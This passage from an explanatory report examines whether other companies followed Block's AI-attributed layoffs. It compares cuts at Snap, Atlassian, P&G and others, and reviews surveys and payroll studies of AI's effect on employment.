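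Challenger records the reasons employers give for job cuts but doesn't check whether AI caused them. Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, as the critics who accused Block of AI washing pointed out. Angelo cites a January report by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which found that many supposedly AI-related layoffs resulted from past over-hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, similarly says that AI was sometimes a cover for the first redundancies attributed to it, which were mainly in finance and IT.

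The count can also be too low. An employer that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce, and one that fears bad publicity can attribute its layoffs to "restructuring" rather than AI.

*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), an online list last updated in October 2026, counts more than 170,000 employees affected that year. Challenger had counted about 120,000 by the end of September. Some of the difference may come from jobs outside the United States, but both figures depend on what companies chose to say.

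### How do other companies' cuts compare with Block's?

中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article from a Chinese financial news site, names Snap and Atlassian alongside Block as technology companies that cited AI for large cuts in 2026. It gives P&G and the insurer Allstate as recent examples from older industries. Three of these can be compared with Block fairly directly:

| Company | Size of the cut | Stated reason | Main difference from Block |
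|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, which makes workplace software | About 1,600 people, or 10% | To free money for AI development and sales to large customers | Much smaller, and meant to pay for new investment |
| Snap, which owns Snapchat | About 1,000 people, or 16% | AI reduces repetitive work, so small teams can do more | Snap had lost money in 2025 |
| P&G | 20–30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030 | Automation and AI, among other reasons | Gradual, and confined to one part of the company |

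Snap's explanation is the most like Dorsey's, but Snap had an obvious financial reason to save money, whereas Dorsey stressed that Block was profitable. Atlassian's reason was different because it was about paying for AI. A company can cut jobs to fund AI spending, just as it might to fund a new factory, even if its AI tools haven't replaced anyone.

P&G's percentage is close to Block's, but P&G has more time to reach it. Even if the company reached 30% by the start of 2030, it would shrink this part of its workforce by about 11% a year, roughly the pace at which Block was shrinking before Dorsey cited AI. Since the plan covers factories and distribution, much of the automation may involve machinery rather than the AI agents Dorsey wrote about. Reports differ on the number of people affected. Puri (2026), in *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*, puts P&G's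 planned reductions at 7,000, about half of what the rise in Ohio would suggest.

P&G's approach is almost the opposite of Dorsey's single cut. P&G can correct mistakes as it goes, but its staff face more than three years of uncertainty, which is the harm Dorsey said he wanted to avoid.

Allstate cited AI as one factor in its job cuts. Insurers together announced 5,711 cuts in November, the industry's highest monthly total on record, so Allstate's cuts that month could not have been much larger than Block's.

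Coinbase may be the closest match on structure, since it replaced managers with "player-coaches" in May, as Dorsey planned to do. Some large employers had reached part of his conclusion before he did. Angelo notes that Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, had already cut 4,000 customer support jobs and said he needed fewer people because AI was doing some of the work. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that the company would probably need a smaller workforce as AI took over tasks. Those statements support Dorsey's view that the change was coming, but they predate his letters and so can't show that companies followed him.

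Unlike Block, Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI systems run on, kept hiring as it expanded its use of AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees in November 2025 to automate every task they could with AI and assured them that they would still have work to do. The company had grown from 29,600 to 36,000 employees in the year to January 2025 and was still hiring thousands. Nvidia is an unusual case because the AI boom created enormous demand for its products, but it shows that heavy use of AI doesn't force a company to shrink.

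### Have companies changed their staff because of AI?

Surveys are better evidence about "the majority of companies" than announcements are, because surveys also cover companies that changed nothing and so had nothing to announce.

The largest survey of executives covered 6,000 people at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published it shortly before Dorsey's announcement. Angelo reports that AI had not yet had a major impact on these firms' operations. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than 90% of executives had seen no effect on employment and almost as many had seen none on productivity.

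If those answers were accurate, fewer than one firm in ten had seen any effect on employment, in either direction. For Dorsey to be right, more than half would have had to restructure by February 2027. Executives might miss small effects, such as a team not replacing someone who left, but they would notice a cut like Block's.

Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at France's central bank, surveyed some 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees between 25 February and 3 April 2026, so almost all the answers came in the weeks after Dorsey's letters. Two thirds of the firms, and 83% of those with 1,000 or more employees, used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. But only 31% of the firms using it, or about a fifth of all the firms surveyed, said they had already become more productive.

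Most firms had adopted AI but had not yet gained much from it. The French firms expected larger productivity gains over the next three years and a "moderately negative" effect on employment, whereas Block cut two fifths of its workforce in a day.

About 6% of Canadian businesses that had adopted AI reported reducing employment because of it. The share among all Canadian businesses must have been lower, since many had not adopted AI.

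Firms that use AI most aren't necessarily the ones that plan to shrink, either. Using a survey of euro area firms, the Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturers and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, with no clear pattern in construction and trade. This doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because a growing company has more money to spend on new software. But the result would be surprising if intensive use usually led companies to conclude, as Dorsey did, that they need fewer employees.

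Company leaders' predictions are much closer to Dorsey's. IBTimes UK's *99% of CEOs Expect AI Layoffs by 2028* (2026) reports that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consultancy Mercer expected AI to reduce headcount within two years. This is the best survey evidence that others share Dorsey's general view. It is weaker evidence that they will copy him, because a chief executive who expects to lose 2% of jobs through retirement would give the same answer as one planning to dismiss 40% of the staff.

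None of the surveys of actual changes covers the whole forecast year. The executive survey came out before that year began, and the French one ended in its sixth week. They show how far most companies were from following Block in early 2026, but measuring their progress over the full year would require a survey from early 2027.

### What do the employment studies measure?

Economists have also looked for AI's effects in employment records. Most of their studies compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do, and many focus on young workers. The studies don't measure how many managers a company has or how it organises its teams, so they test Dorsey's forecast only indirectly.

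The most detailed American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026. It follows the same firms throughout and sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception:

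- in the two most exposed groups of occupations, their employment fell by about 11%
- in the three least exposed groups, it grew by about 10%

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. At Block, by contrast, Dorsey dismissed thousands of existing employees of all ages. A company that hires fewer graduates may be responding to the same technology, but it keeps its current staff and can keep its structure.

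Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they account for workers' education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. Their sample also contains too many large firms to represent the whole economy. That is partly useful for testing Dorsey's forecast, because large firms are the most likely to have layers of management to remove. If most of them had cut two fifths of their staff, the payroll records would show an obvious fall. The data end only four months after his letter, so they can't rule out a wave of cuts later in the year.

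Evidence from other countries also points to weaker hiring. The Bank of Canada found that people in occupations highly exposed to AI faced a greater risk of unemployment after 2019, mainly because those without work had more trouble finding it. The rate at which people lost or left jobs stayed about the same in more and less exposed occupations. France's central bank reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not visibly fallen.

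Canadian employers have also hired fewer young people in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the weak hiring is partly due to the economy as a whole.

Figures for the whole American job market are more recent but less specific. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4%. One weak month could have many causes, and an unemployment rate that low is hard to reconcile with mass layoffs at most companies.

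### Was Dorsey early, or wrong?

Some people thought other companies would soon reach the same conclusion as Block. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that AI had advanced rapidly in the months before the cut, and that this "may be the beginning of a new trend" threatening white-collar jobs. The leadership expert Stephen Miles was more admiring than worried. He called Dorsey's decision "exceptionally executed" and praised his belief that Block could be better with fewer people (Brady, 2026, *3 questions every CEO needs to ask*).

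The November figures give this view some support. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles them, said insurers and makers of consumer products were now tying AI to long-term plans for their work. Companies that begin such plans in 2026 may have a very different structure by 2030. But Dorsey gave an earlier date. If most large companies take until 2030 to reorganise as he described, he will have been right about the direction, but an investor who relied on his forecast would have expected the change at least three years too soon.

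Others worried that Block's example would spread whether or not Dorsey was right about AI. Angelo reported warnings of a chain reaction of layoffs, and Korinek expected that once a few companies had started, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit." A company with lower costs can charge less, so its rivals may have to cut their own costs to keep their customers. Even without competition on price, directors who saw Block's shares jump after the announcement had a reason to write a similar letter, especially if they owned shares in their own company.

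In that case, Dorsey's forecast could be partly self-fulfilling. Telling investors that most companies are "late" pressures other chief executives to explain why they haven't acted. But companies that copied Block for this reason would be weak evidence for his argument, since they would have acted on the share price rather than their own experience with AI.

Some evidence suggests that other financial technology companies imitated Block. The industry announced 15,034 job cuts in the United States through November, about three and a half times as many as a year earlier. If Block made 4,200 of those cuts, the rest of the industry announced about two and a half times as many as the whole industry had in 2025. But these companies use similar AI tools, and many of them hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut jobs without Block's example. The quiet months from August to October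 are also evidence against a chain reaction across the whole economy, because the monthly numbers should have kept rising if each AI-related cut were prompting others.

So far, the evidence best fits the view that organisations change slowly. Angelo cites a 2025 report by the consultancy McKinsey that found nearly two thirds of companies had yet to expand their use of AI beyond limited trials. Brady argues that a company has to change its processes, habits and software before it can work in a new way, and that large cuts can be "dumb cuts". Genre and Parpais concluded that the main difficulty for French firms had shifted from adopting AI to making lasting organisational improvements with it.

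Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, told *Human Resources Director* that many AI projects fail because managers begin by asking what they can automate. She thinks they should start with a business problem and then test whether AI solves it better than the existing method. That takes time, and managers may find that better information would help a team more than job cuts would.

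The price of AI can also slow companies down. Shelagh Glaser, the finance chief of Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, said in October that the cost "was pretty reasonable until it wasn't", according to Rogelberg. If an employee costs $200,000 a year and the agents doing the same work cost $150,000, the company saves only $50,000 a year and may need several years to recover the cost of severance and reorganisation. Cheaper models would make replacing employees more attractive, but a company that expects prices to fall has a reason to wait.
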